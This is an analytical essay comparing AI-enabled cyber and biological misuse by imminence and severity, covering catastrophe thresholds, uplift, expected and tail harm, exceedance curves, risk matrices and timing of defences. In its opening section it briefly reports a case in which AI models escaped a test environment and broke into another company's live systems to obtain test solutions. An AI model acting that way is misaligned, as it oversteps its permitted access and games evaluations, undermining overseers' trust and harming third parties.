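# Which AI misuse risk comes first and which is worst: imminence and severity in comparing cyber and biological threats

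## Two claims that sound alike: "it will come first" and "it will be worst"

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to cause harm. Much of the debate about how bad it could get concerns cyberattacks, in which intruders break into computer systems to steal, extort or disrupt, and biological attacks, in which someone spreads a disease or a toxin. Developers of the most advanced AI models test them for abilities that would help with either, as Chin notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

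Cyber and biology are each a *misuse channel*, a route by which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. A gang that has a chatbot write its fraudulent emails is using the cyber channel. An intrusion that no person set out to cause is not misuse. The think tank CSIS describes such a case in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the live systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the test's solutions.

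People who compare the two channels, officials and executives among them, sometimes call one of them the "nearest-term catastrophic risk". A listener can take the phrase in two ways:

- AI-enabled cyberattacks will cause a catastrophe sooner than AI-enabled biological attacks will.
- An AI-enabled biological attack would cause a greater catastrophe than an AI-enabled cyberattack would.

One misuse risk can come first while another is worst, so someone who believes both claims could name either risk as the greater one. *Imminence* is how soon people expect a harm to occur, and *severity* is how large the harm is if it occurs, in deaths, money or lasting damage. A flood forecast for Thursday is more imminent than one forecast for the spring, but the spring flood may be the one that destroys a bridge. Records of last year's AI-assisted break-ins bear almost entirely on imminence, while an estimate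 of the deaths in an engineered pandemic bears almost entirely on severity.

The word "concern" also blurs this distinction. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved. They then admitted that a scenario might worry people because it was disastrous, because it was likely, or both, in a passage quoted by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in *Catastrophic AI misuse*. The researchers' answers can't be used to tell which of these reasons applied.

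### Four dates that "near" may refer to

The earliest date is when some model gains a capability. Developers and testing institutes check for that capability by giving the model tasks under controlled conditions, often before release.

The next date is when someone who would misuse the capability can obtain it. A criminal can't use a model that only its developer's staff can run. Outsiders may gain access by defeating the safeguards on a public product, by theft, or by waiting for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).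 Both figures are for cyber, and there is no reason to assume that the lag is the same in biology. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this gap an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, meaning a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers can lengthen it by first giving a model only to selected users. An article in Lawfare argues that this lets defenders find software flaws and distribute fixes before attackers have the same tool.

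A third date is that of the first attack. For cyber, it has passed. According to the security association ASIS International, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use general-purpose AI in their operations. But this is a low standard, which counts a thief who had a chatbot tidy up one email as well as one whose software agent ran the whole break-in. For biology, the record is nearly empty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats the lack of biological attacks in recent years as an upper bound on the risk so far. That lack is weaker evidence about years in which the tools will be better.

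The fourth date is that of the first catastrophic attack. Read strictly, "nearest-term catastrophic risk" refers only to this date. The gap between the first attack and the first catastrophic one may differ a good deal between cyber and biological threats. Attackers can go on using AI for ordinary cybercrime for years without causing a catastrophe. With a disease that spreads from person to person, the first successful attack might be the catastrophe, although many conceivable biological attacks would stay small.

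Someone with good evidence about when a capability will arrive may slide into a claim about when it will cause harm. A formula from Wisakanto and colleagues, cited by Murray and colleagues, guards against this by splitting the probability of harm into three parts: the probability that the capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if it is misused. A striking test result establishes that the capability exists but leaves the other two probabilities unchanged.

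Since nobody knows these dates in advance, analysts estimate the probability of an event within a period. The *horizon* is the period over which they compare risks, such as one year or ten. An insurer writing yearly policies has a shorter horizon than an engineer designing a dam. The *annual probability* is the chance that the event happens in a given year. It might rise from 1 percent in 2027 to 3 percent in 2029 if the model an attacker needs becomes free to download in between.

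Time horizons differ even within a single document. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials score likelihood and impact on separate scales, which is the distinction at issue here. But they assess malicious risks over two years, because such threats change quickly, and all other risks over five. The register's likelihoods for a cyberattack and a natural pandemic therefore can't be compared directly.

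### Three sizes that "worst" may refer to

"Worst" may refer to the typical loss from an attack. For a cyberattack, that could be a small firm locked out of its files for a week.

It may also refer to *expected harm*, the average harm over all outcomes within a stated period, weighted by probability. A town that has slight earthquake damage most years and a ruinous earthquake once a century has an expected yearly harm well above the damage in an ordinary year. Or it may refer to *tail harm*, the harm in the rare worst outcomes, for example the worst 1 in 100, which for this town is the harm from the ruinous earthquake.

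Whether cyber or biological misuse is worse may depend on whether we compare typical harm, worst-case harm or expected harm. If most attempts at biological attack fail and hurt nobody, the typical attempt does less damage than the typical ransomware attack, but the rare worst cases may be far worse. Expected harm depends on how probable those cases are, which is the number people know least about.

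Expected harm is also the number that risk models estimate least well. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the expected yearly losses in dollars from nine kinds of cyberattack. They concede that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare catastrophes account for much of the average, and that experts find such extremes hard to judge by intuition. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. An *exceedance curve* plots this probability for each size of loss. One point on the curve might show a 5 percent chance of losing more than $10 billion next year. Two channels with the same expected harm can have quite different curves.

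Planners often use another measure of severity. The register's "reasonable worst-case scenario" is the worst plausible version of a risk once officials have set aside highly unlikely extremes. That is sensible for deciding how many generators a hospital needs, but it is a poor basis for comparing cyber and biological attacks if they differ mainly in the extremes. Wording can also hide which measure is being used. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of an expert survey, describes the leading risks as those with the "most severe expected harms". That could mean the largest harms that experts foresee or the largest average harms.

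Then there is the word "catastrophic". A *catastrophe threshold* is the number of deaths or dollars above which a law, company or survey calls a harm catastrophic; a rule that counted anything above 1,000 deaths would include a disaster that killed 1,200 people and leave out one that killed 800. The thresholds in use are far apart:

- California's law on advanced AI models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), draws the line at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
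- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a line for "severe harm" at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- The survey that MIT summarises put it at more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, with room for "civilizational-scale" harms that have no price, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

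Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no general number at all and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning.

The choice of threshold can bias a ranking before anyone looks at the evidence. A cyberattack that killed no one but cost $150 billion would be a catastrophe by the survey's definition but not by OpenAI's. An outbreak that killed 10,000 people would meet OpenAI's threshold, but would meet the survey's only if its economic cost were high enough. California's definition also treats the two risks differently. For biological weapons, expert-level assistance from a model is enough, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. That clause excludes an AI-assisted attack directed by a criminal gang, however much damage it does.

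### More attacks, or larger ones

AI can add to either channel by bringing in more attackers, letting each attacker make more attacks, or raising the maximum damage one attack can do. Analysts call this contribution *uplift*, meaning how much AI raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task compared with other available help. If two novices in ten manage a task with a search engine and five in ten manage it with a chatbot, the uplift is 30 percentage points. Uplift depends on the baseline, and OpenAI measures its biological threshold against the tools available in 2021, so its figure also includes whatever earlier AI models had already added.

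Murray and colleagues build each of their cyber scenarios from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They call combined growth in the first two "volume uplift" and a better chance of success "efficacy uplift". Both lead to more successful attacks of the same size as before. "Target uplift" lets the same attacker go after larger and better defended victims, which makes each attack more severe. In their ransomware scenarios, AI brought more attackers to small firms but few more to large ones, so attacks became more numerous, with little sign that they became larger. This result is tentative because language models stood in for human experts in eight of the nine scenarios.

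Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, made the same distinction for biology between two kinds of tool. Language models can explain existing knowledge to people who lack training, and so may increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. Biological design tools, trained on biological data, may help experts make biological agents worse than any known today, and so increase the maximum harm an attack could cause. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time, and expected that the two kinds of tool combined could make it possible for more people to cause that greater harm.

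Two developers have since set thresholds that follow this distinction. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it makes biological attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent, or increases the number of cyberattacks of existing kinds. The "Critical" level covers new threats, which in biology could kill millions. Anthropic likewise has one threshold for helping people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and another for helping with novel weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

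A single attack becomes more severe only if the maximum damage it can do increases. More attacks still matter because they raise the total damage each year, and each attempt is another chance for one of the rare, extremely damaging attacks that are already possible. An increase in the number of attacks can therefore make a catastrophe happen sooner without making the worst possible attack any worse.

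How severe cyberattacks could become is still disputed. 80,000 Hours holds that even the most damaging cyberattack would not come near human extinction, while engineered pandemics could be much deadlier than natural ones. It allows, however, that a cyberattack might open the way to other weapons. CSIS argues that AI makes cyberattacks more severe by finding and exploiting flaws at a speed and scale beyond teams of human experts. The two positions are compatible, because cyberattacks could become much more severe and still fall short of causing extinction.

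### What each claim needs

People who call a risk "nearest-term" often want their listeners to work on it first, but that is a separate claim. Whether a risk should come first depends on how much extra harm we should expect if work on it starts later instead of now. If a city puts off building a flood barrier by a year, that extra harm includes the flood damage expected during the additional year without one. Delay can also add a lot of expected harm when a danger is distant, if the defence takes a long time to build.

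| What the speaker may be claiming | Evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|
| Models can already help with this kind of attack | Capability tests, with a stated comparison such as a search engine |
| Attackers can get hold of that help | Tests of safeguards; the lag between closed and open-weight models |
| Attacks have begun | Incident records that establish what AI contributed |
| A catastrophe will come through this channel first | One catastrophe threshold for both channels, and annual probabilities for each over the same horizon |
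| The typical attack does more damage | Loss records that include small, failed and unreported attacks |
| It will do more harm on average | Probabilities and sizes for the whole range of outcomes, in a common unit |
| Its worst outcomes are worse | Exceedance curves, or models of events larger than any on record |
| Work on it should start first | The cost of delay for each channel |

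## How timing, probability and size of harm combine

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) say that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They list each scenario *s* in a table with its probability *p* and the damage *x* it would do, and define risk as the whole table, written as the set of triplets {(s, p, x)}. Analysts still use this definition, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies it to AI. Murray and colleagues build their cyber scenarios from much the same elements.

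The triplet has no entry for time. Timing comes in through *p*, because the annual probability can differ from one year to the next. If p₁ is the annual probability in the first year and L₁ the mean loss from an event in that year, and so on up to year T, then

expected harm over T years = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_T L_T

Insurers use the one-year version of this sum. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), a paper for actuaries, calculates it for five categories of hurricane, using made-up losses. A Category 5 storm, the most severe, has an annual probability of 0.3% and a loss of 15 million, so it adds 45,000 to the average annual loss. A Category 2 storm has an annual probability of 3% and a loss of 3 million, so it adds 90,000, twice as much as the Category 5 storm.

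### An invented example

The numbers below are invented for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for cyber or biology. An attack through channel A has an annual probability of 20%, starting today, and costs $50 billion. An attack through channel B is impossible for the first two years, then has an annual probability of 1% and costs $10 trillion.

| Horizon | Expected harm, A | Expected harm, B | Chance of at least one attack, A | Chance of at least one attack, B |
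|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $10 billion | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 2 years | $20 billion | 0 | 36% | 0 |
| 3 years | $30 billion | $100 billion | 49% | 1% |
| 5 years | $50 billion | $300 billion | 67% | 3% |
| 10 years | $100 billion | $800 billion | 89% | 8% |

A adds $10 billion of expected harm every year. B adds nothing for two years and then $100 billion a year. The two totals are equal at the crossover time T, where 10T = 100(T − 2), which gives a T of about 2.2 years. B therefore overtakes A within three months of becoming possible.

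If both probabilities stayed the same indefinitely, the first attack would come through A about 97 times in 100. A is also far more likely than B to happen within five years, but B has six times the expected harm over that period.

We can add the annual figures to get the expected totals in the table even if one attack makes the next more or less likely, as long as each annual probability is the one we would give today. The formula for the chance of at least one attack assumes that the years are independent. For A, it gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, over five years. Real attacks may attract imitators or prompt better defences, and either would change that figure.

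### How easily the order reverses

B's lead at five years looks comfortable, but it depends on numbers that nobody would know well:

- If B's annual probability is below about 0.17% instead of 1%, A has the larger five-year total.
- If B's loss is $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion, B's total is $30 billion against A's $50 billion. B then adds $10 billion a year, exactly as much as A, so it never makes up the two years it missed.
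- If B becomes possible only after four and a half years, the two are level at five.

We would be slow to learn from experience that an estimate of the probability was wrong. The chance of three years without an attack through B is 97% if the annual probability is 1%, and 99.5% if it is 0.17%. Three years without an attack would therefore be little evidence for one figure over the other, even though the ranking depends on which one we use.

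Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which people measure by counting, from probability, which expresses how confident someone is. They calibrate probability with a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Giving B, which has never happened, a probability of 1% means being as confident that it will happen as that a blind draw will produce a coupon numbered 10 or lower. In their view, a lack of data is no reason to avoid probabilities, and even the absence of an event is evidence that people can weigh using Bayes' theorem. But B's 1% would still come mostly from judgement, whereas A's 20% could come from counting attacks.

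For this reason Kaplan and Garrick add a second level to their definition, in which each frequency has its own range of uncertainty. Suppose we think B's annual probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is still 1%, and the five-year expected harm is still $300 billion. But B's expected harm is $30 billion if the lower probability is right and $570 billion if the higher one is, so there is an even chance that A is the larger risk, which the $300 billion average doesn't show.

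The ranking also depends on the unit of damage. Kaplan and Garrick note that damage may have several dimensions, such as loss of life and loss of property, and that the risk must then be represented by a surface instead of a curve. A single ranking requires converting one kind of damage into the other. If B's damage is a million deaths, it comes to $10 trillion at $10 million a life, but only $1 trillion at $1 million a life, which is low enough to put A ahead.

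### Exceedance curves that cross

Kaplan and Garrick consider it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence. Multiplication equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss whenever their products match, but Kaplan and Garrick find these "clearly not the same thing at all". They prefer to speak of probability *and* consequence, and they identify risk with the whole curve of probability against damage, called the exceedance curve.

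To draw one, an analyst lists the scenarios from worst to mildest and keeps a running total of their probabilities. In the actuaries' hurricane table, the chance of a loss of at least 15 million in a year is 0.3%, the chance of at least 8 million is 0.9%, and the chance of any hurricane loss is 8.7%. Insurers often convert these figures into a "return period", which is one divided by the annual probability, or 333 years for the Category 5 storm. Channel B has a return period of 100 years once it becomes possible. An attack is as likely in the first of those years as in the hundredth, although it is easy to mistake a return period for a date.

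The curves for the largest single loss over five years cross at $50 billion. A's curve is flat at 67% up to that amount and then drops to zero, while B's is flat at 3% up to $10 trillion. A is therefore more likely to cause a loss of at least $10 billion, but B is more likely to cause one of at least $60 billion.

Where the curves cross also depends on whether losses are counted per attack or added together. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* distinguishes a curve for the largest loss in a year from a curve for the year's total losses, and proves that the two nearly coincide when a second event is very unlikely. They would nearly coincide for B but not for A, because several attacks through A could well occur within five years. No single attack through A can exceed $100 billion, the threshold in the expert survey that MIT summarised. But the chance of three or more attacks through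 A, with a combined cost of at least $150 billion, is about 6%, twice the chance of any attack through B. A threshold for "catastrophic" therefore can't settle which channel ranks higher unless it specifies whether losses are added together.

Even a ranking by "tail harm" depends on where the tail begins. In the worst 1 in 20 of possible five-year periods, A's total cost is at least $150 billion, while the minimum for B is zero because B has only a 3% chance of happening. In the worst 1 in 100, the minimum is still $150 billion for A but $10 trillion for B.

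These disputes disappear if one curve is at or above the other at every size of loss. Every measure that depends only on the probabilities and counts larger losses as worse will then rank the two risks the same way. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) explains this rule, which statisticians call stochastic order. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the measure chosen. Kaplan and Garrick drew crossing curves for two designs and concluded that neither risk could readily be called the bigger. They add that one can always compare the risks by reducing each curve to a single number, but that doing so discards a great deal of information.

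### Averages that depend on the extremes

So far each channel has had one fixed loss. Real losses vary, and for some kinds of disaster they vary so much that the average is hard to estimate. The standard model for this is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (m/x)^α, where *m* is the smallest loss the model covers and the exponent α sets how quickly large losses become rare. Doubling *x* cuts that chance to a quarter if the exponent is 2, and to a half if it is 1. The mean is αm/(α − 1) for exponents above 1, and infinite otherwise.

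With a minimum loss of $10 billion, the formula gives these results:

| Exponent | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of expected harm from the worst 1% of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $14 billion | $20 billion | 10% |
| 1.1 | $19 billion | $110 billion | 66% |
| 1 or below | $20 billion at exponent 1, more below it | infinite | undefined |

From the first row to the second, the typical event barely changes, but the mean grows more than fivefold. More than three-quarters of that increase comes from the worst 1% of events, which a record of a few dozen losses would probably miss. An analyst could therefore know the typical loss well and still be badly wrong about the expected harm.

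Any list of real losses has a finite average, even if the losses come from a distribution with an infinite mean. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that if we collected many such lists, most of their averages would be moderate and a few would be enormous, so the average of one list would be a poor guide to the next. More data doesn't fix this, because the average keeps growing as the list gets longer.

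Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models against the objection that no loss can really have an infinite mean, since the world contains a finite amount of money. They reply that such models often fit the data better. Capping the losses makes the mean finite, but its value then depends on the cap. With an exponent of 0.65 and the same $10 billion minimum, the mean is about $125 billion if losses can't exceed $1 trillion and about $700 billion if they can reach $100 trillion. The data don't determine the cap, so someone has to choose it. This problem affects both cyber and biology, since the estimates that Chen and Wang collect put the exponent at 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and below 1 for pandemic deaths.

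A heavy tail can also reverse the order of channels A and B. Suppose A's losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $10 billion, instead of always being $50 billion. A is expected to have one attack in five years, so its expected five-year total equals the mean loss. That mean is $110 billion if the distribution's exponent is 1.1, which is below B's $300 billion, but about $343 billion if the exponent is 1.03. Even with 100 recorded losses, the standard error of the estimated exponent would be about 0.1, which is larger than the difference between 1.03 and 1.1.

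If losses follow a heavy-tailed power law, AI can also raise the expected largest loss by making attacks more numerous, even if it doesn't make them more powerful. Ten times as many attacks make the expected largest loss about eight times as big at an exponent of 1.1, and about three times as big at an exponent of 2.

### Why likelihood and impact boxes can misorder risks

Many organisations avoid this arithmetic by using a risk matrix, a grid with classes of likelihood along one side, classes of impact along the other, and a colour or rating in each box. Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

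*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a US military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and a second spills 10 pounds once a week. Both fall into the highest frequency class, but the first leak's severity is classed as negligible and the second's as marginal or critical, so the second gets the higher risk rating. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

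Better labels wouldn't remove the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post explaining Cox's proofs, gives the geometric reason. If risk is probability times impact, hazards with the same risk lie on a curve that slopes down across the grid. The edges of the boxes are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow the curve, and some boxes must contain hazards from both sides of it.

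The errors are worst when the more likely hazards are less severe. Cox demonstrates this with a two-by-two matrix and a set of hazards whose frequency and severity always add up to the same number. If the sum is 0.75 and "high" starts at 0.5 on both scales, a hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is high on severity and rated "medium", although its risk is only 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is low on both scales and rated "low", although its risk is 0.14. Every "medium" hazard in this set has less risk than every "low" one. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for such cases because tossing a coin would rank the hazards better.

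It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) applied a matrix to infections from blood transfusions in Canada, where the more common infections tended to be milder (a correlation of −0.81). Risks rated "low" differed by a factor of 1,000, but the actual infections showed no reversed ratings. Reversals appeared only after the paper added hypothetical infections that fitted the pattern of the data. The paper concluded that a matrix may inform a decision but shouldn't drive it.

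Comparing frequent, limited cyberattacks with rare, very large biological ones would be the kind of comparison Cox warns about. On a four-box grid, channel A is likely with a lower impact and channel B is unlikely with a higher impact, so both are "medium". If the top impact class starts at $500 billion, B stays in the same box whether its loss is $10 trillion or $1 trillion, even though that difference reverses the five-year ranking of the two channels.

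A more carefully designed matrix can do worse still. Cox set out three modest requirements:

- Every risk in the top category must exceed every risk in the bottom one.
- Nothing may jump straight from the bottom category to the top with a small change.
- Equal risks must get equal ratings, at least in the two extreme categories.

He then proved that any matrix that meets all three must give its lowest rating to the entire bottom row, which holds the least likely hazards, however severe they are. This is because each box in that row includes hazards whose probability is close to zero, and these are tiny risks at any impact on the scale. If B's 1% falls into that row, the consistency rules require the matrix to rate B as low.

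Krisper instead proposes estimating a range for each input, simulating many possible years, and comparing the resulting exceedance curve with the losses the organisation is prepared to accept. This shows the uncertainty, though the tail of the curve still depends on judgement.

### From "first" to "worst"

Channels A and B supply a counterexample to each of these inferences:

- **"A will come first, so an attack through A would do more damage."** A almost certainly comes first, and an attack through B costs 200 times as much.
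- **"A is more likely to happen within five years, so it has more expected harm over five years."** The chances are 67% and 3%, and the expected totals are $50 billion and $300 billion.
- **"A has more expected harm now, so it will have more over a longer horizon."** This stops being true after 2.2 years.
- **"A has more expected harm, so its worst outcomes are worse."** If B's loss is $1 trillion, A has the higher expected harm at every horizon, while B's worst attack is still 20 times as costly as A's.

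The worse risk also need not come first or have more expected harm. If B's annual probability were 0.1%, B would still have by far the larger loss but the smaller total expected harm over five years.

When risks are compared by expected harm, the inference that the first risk is also the worst can be correct in two situations. One is when the horizon ends before the crossover. An insurer writing a one-year policy today can correctly treat A as the larger risk, though the same reasoning would mislead someone planning for a decade. The other is when A's annual probability times its mean loss is at least as large as B's in every year of the horizon. This would be true if both channels had the same mean loss and A's annual probability never fell below B's. But equal mean loss is a claim about severity, and the date of the first attack is no evidence for it.

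A is worse than B by every reasonable measure only if A's exceedance curve is at or above B's at every size of loss, including sizes that neither channel has yet produced.

Finally, the early harm might help cause the later one. If one in forty attacks through A led to a $10 trillion loss, A's five-year expected harm would rise from $50 billion to $300 billion and match B's. The analyst should then include that loss in A's scenarios and count it only once, since Kaplan and Garrick require scenarios that don't overlap. A's higher rank would depend on the one-in-forty link, which needs its own evidence.

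## When it is right to deal with the nearest danger first

There may be good reasons to work on the nearest danger first, even if it is not the worst. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the best-known ones in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He advises giving extra priority to risks that are soon, sudden and sharp.

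### Soon, sudden and sharp

Ord gives three reasons for dealing first with risks that are *soon*. First, people can only deal with an early risk now, while later ones can wait. Second, later risks will probably get more money and attention, since humanity will be more powerful by then and more people will have noticed the danger. Third, it is easier to see what to do about a near danger, and work on a distant one may turn out to be misdirected.

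A *sudden* risk does its damage quickly once it starts. Climate change gives the public and governments time to react, whereas a fast-spreading pandemic may not. A *sharp* risk is unlikely to cause smaller disasters, or "warning shots", before a large one. People usually respond to a problem after noticing it, so work done in advance is worth more where that is likely to fail.

The case for "soon" also exists as a formula. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for a world in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years (S, for soon) with work for a world in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now (L, for later). The value *v* of a little extra work on each compares as follows:

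v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here *p* is the probability of having to face the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will be, and *r* is the total work done on the problem by the time a solution is needed. The last ratio is inverted because returns diminish. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumptions, the 11th researcher adds about ten times as much as the 101st. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. Their product is 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

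A second model assumes that work on a problem attracts more work, so that effort grows exponentially. In this model, work on the later scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and concluded that together they only weakly support doing more about the early scenario. The inputs were also so uncertain that the first model's answer ranges from about 0.1, using the lowest estimates for all three ratios, to about 150, using the highest.

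The factor of 10 came from decades of additional work on the later problem, and it would be much smaller for cyber and biological threats if they arrive only two or three years apart. The formula also leaves out the size of the harm, because both scenarios it compares could end in the same existential catastrophe. Cyber and biological attacks may differ enormously in size, and a threefold advantage for the nearer risk is outweighed if the later one is more than three times as harmful. Ord's advice has the same limit, since it is about risks whose worst outcomes are all roughly equally bad. Cyber and biological threats don't meet that condition if 80,000 Hours is right that even the most damaging cyberattack would fall well short of extinction.

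With that caution, Ord's three words can still be applied to cyber and biological threats. Cyber seems to be the sooner threat, because attackers already use AI there. But Ord's "soon" refers to the first catastrophe, and it is less certain that a cyber catastrophe would come before a biological one.

The "sharp" criterion favours biology, because cyber defenders see smaller incidents all the time, while a contagious disease may give no such warning. But small incidents help only if people act on them. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that a warning must, among other things, make an impression and come while prevention is still possible. A hundred ransomware cases may fail both tests if everyone regards them as routine.

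"Sudden" is harder to apply. Ord's reason depends on whether the damage happens faster than people can respond. Malicious software can spread worldwide in hours, faster than any disease, but a company with good backups may be running again in days, while a new disease can spread for months before there is a vaccine. By that measure, biological threats are more sudden, though a cyberattack that destroyed power equipment for which there were no spare parts would be an exception.

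So the test supports both choices, and Ord doesn't say how to weigh soon, sudden and sharp against each other. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of critical notes on the book, lists this as a gap in the chapter, along with what to do when one risk is more important and another is sooner. The notes also quote Ord's starting rule, that the world should divide its resources among equally tractable risks in proportion to how much each adds to total risk. That contribution depends on the risk's probability and size, and a risk can then move up in priority if it is soon, sudden or sharp.

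### Practice on nearer risks

Another argument for starting with the near danger is that people learn from it. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023), the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that long-term risks are too abstract and distant for policymakers to approach directly. He thought it might be best to address them through "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them".

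In his testimony, Amodei grouped the misuse of AI in cybersecurity and in biology together as nearer risks, expected within two to three years, and was especially worried about biology. The long-term risks he described come from highly autonomous AI, up to a threat to humanity as a whole. In that argument, dealing with both kinds of misuse is practice for the long-term risks, so it is not a case for dealing with cyber first and biology afterwards.

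Dealing with cyber threats first could give defenders practice for biological ones, but how much this helps depends on what carries over. Testing a model before release, watching accounts for suspicious use and protecting a model's parameters from theft are much the same job for both, so a team that has done them for cyber will probably do them better for biology. Finding a software flaw and sending out a fix, however, teaches very little about making a vaccine. The practice is also of no use if it finishes after the biological threat has arrived.

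### More probable threats

In their TIME essay *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) call for more attention to probable threats, not only the most apocalyptic ones. They think that AI companies and their advisers have focused on one scenario, in which a lone terrorist makes a pandemic virus, and have neglected chemical weapons, improvised explosives, non-contagious biological agents, and attacks by states and organised groups. These "lesser" threats could still kill many people. They also involve different technical steps, so testing whether a model would help someone make a pandemic virus doesn't show whether it would help with the others.

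Hersman and Nelson's argument rests partly on expected harm, but their essay doesn't give the probabilities or amounts of harm needed to support it. Their other argument is that smaller threats can give warning of larger ones, and it doesn't depend on those numbers. Someone who asks an AI model about a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, and a safety system that reacts only to the most catastrophic threats will miss the early signs. This is plausible, though they give no example of an attacker who took that path.

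The essay makes neither point about cyber, which it leaves out of its list of neglected threats. The expected-harm point applies easily to cyber. The rehearsal point applies less well, because breaking into computers is poor preparation for making a biological weapon. Hersman and Nelson ask for the probable threats to be covered in addition to pandemics, not instead of them.

### The latest start date

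All these arguments leave out how long a defence takes to build. Nearness affects the *cost of delay*, the extra harm from starting later, only through a subtraction:

latest start date = date the danger arrives − time needed to build the defence

Waiting does no harm before that date, but each month of waiting after it adds a month in which the danger is present without a defence.

If the defence against a present danger takes six months to build, work on it should have started six months ago. If the defence against a danger two years away takes three years to build, work on it should have started a year ago, so it is further behind even though the danger has not arrived. The table assumes that each defence works completely once finished and not at all before.

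| Order of work | Near danger, time without a defence | Distant danger, time without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Both start now | 6 months | 1 year |
| One team, near danger first | 6 months | 1½ years |
| One team, distant danger first | 3½ years | 1 year |

If there are enough people, work on both dangers should start now. If there is only one team, dealing with the near danger first shortens exposure to it by three years and lengthens exposure to the distant one by six months. This reduces total expected harm unless the distant danger does more than six times as much expected harm per year. The near danger should therefore often come first, but largely because its defence is quick to build and delays the other work only briefly.

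In the invented example, channel A causes expected harm of $10 billion a year from today, and channel B causes $100 billion a year from the third year. The ratio of B's annual harm to A's is ten, so the distant danger, B, goes first. Expected harm before both defences are ready then totals $135 billion, compared with $155 billion if A goes first and $105 billion if work on both defences starts today.

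In both cyber and biology, some defences take much longer to build than others. A utility can install a software fix in days but may need years to replace its old control systems. A developer can add a filter for dangerous biology questions fairly quickly, but new vaccine factories take much longer. Cyber can therefore be the nearer danger while its slower defences are badly late. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. That June, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* cited an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, and predicted an open equivalent of Mythos within a year. With a lag of six to nine months, a three-year overhaul of vulnerable systems would have had to begin around the end of 2023 to be ready in time.

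### Reasons to wait, and reasons not to

One argument against starting early is what Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* calls nearsightedness, meaning that more distant threats are harder to make out. Ord thought that specific research done decades ahead could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it might address the wrong risk or somebody else might have done it anyway. *The Precipice*, as quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to the book, makes the point briefly: "Early action is higher leverage, but more easily wasted." This objection is much weaker for a danger two years away than for one thirty years away.

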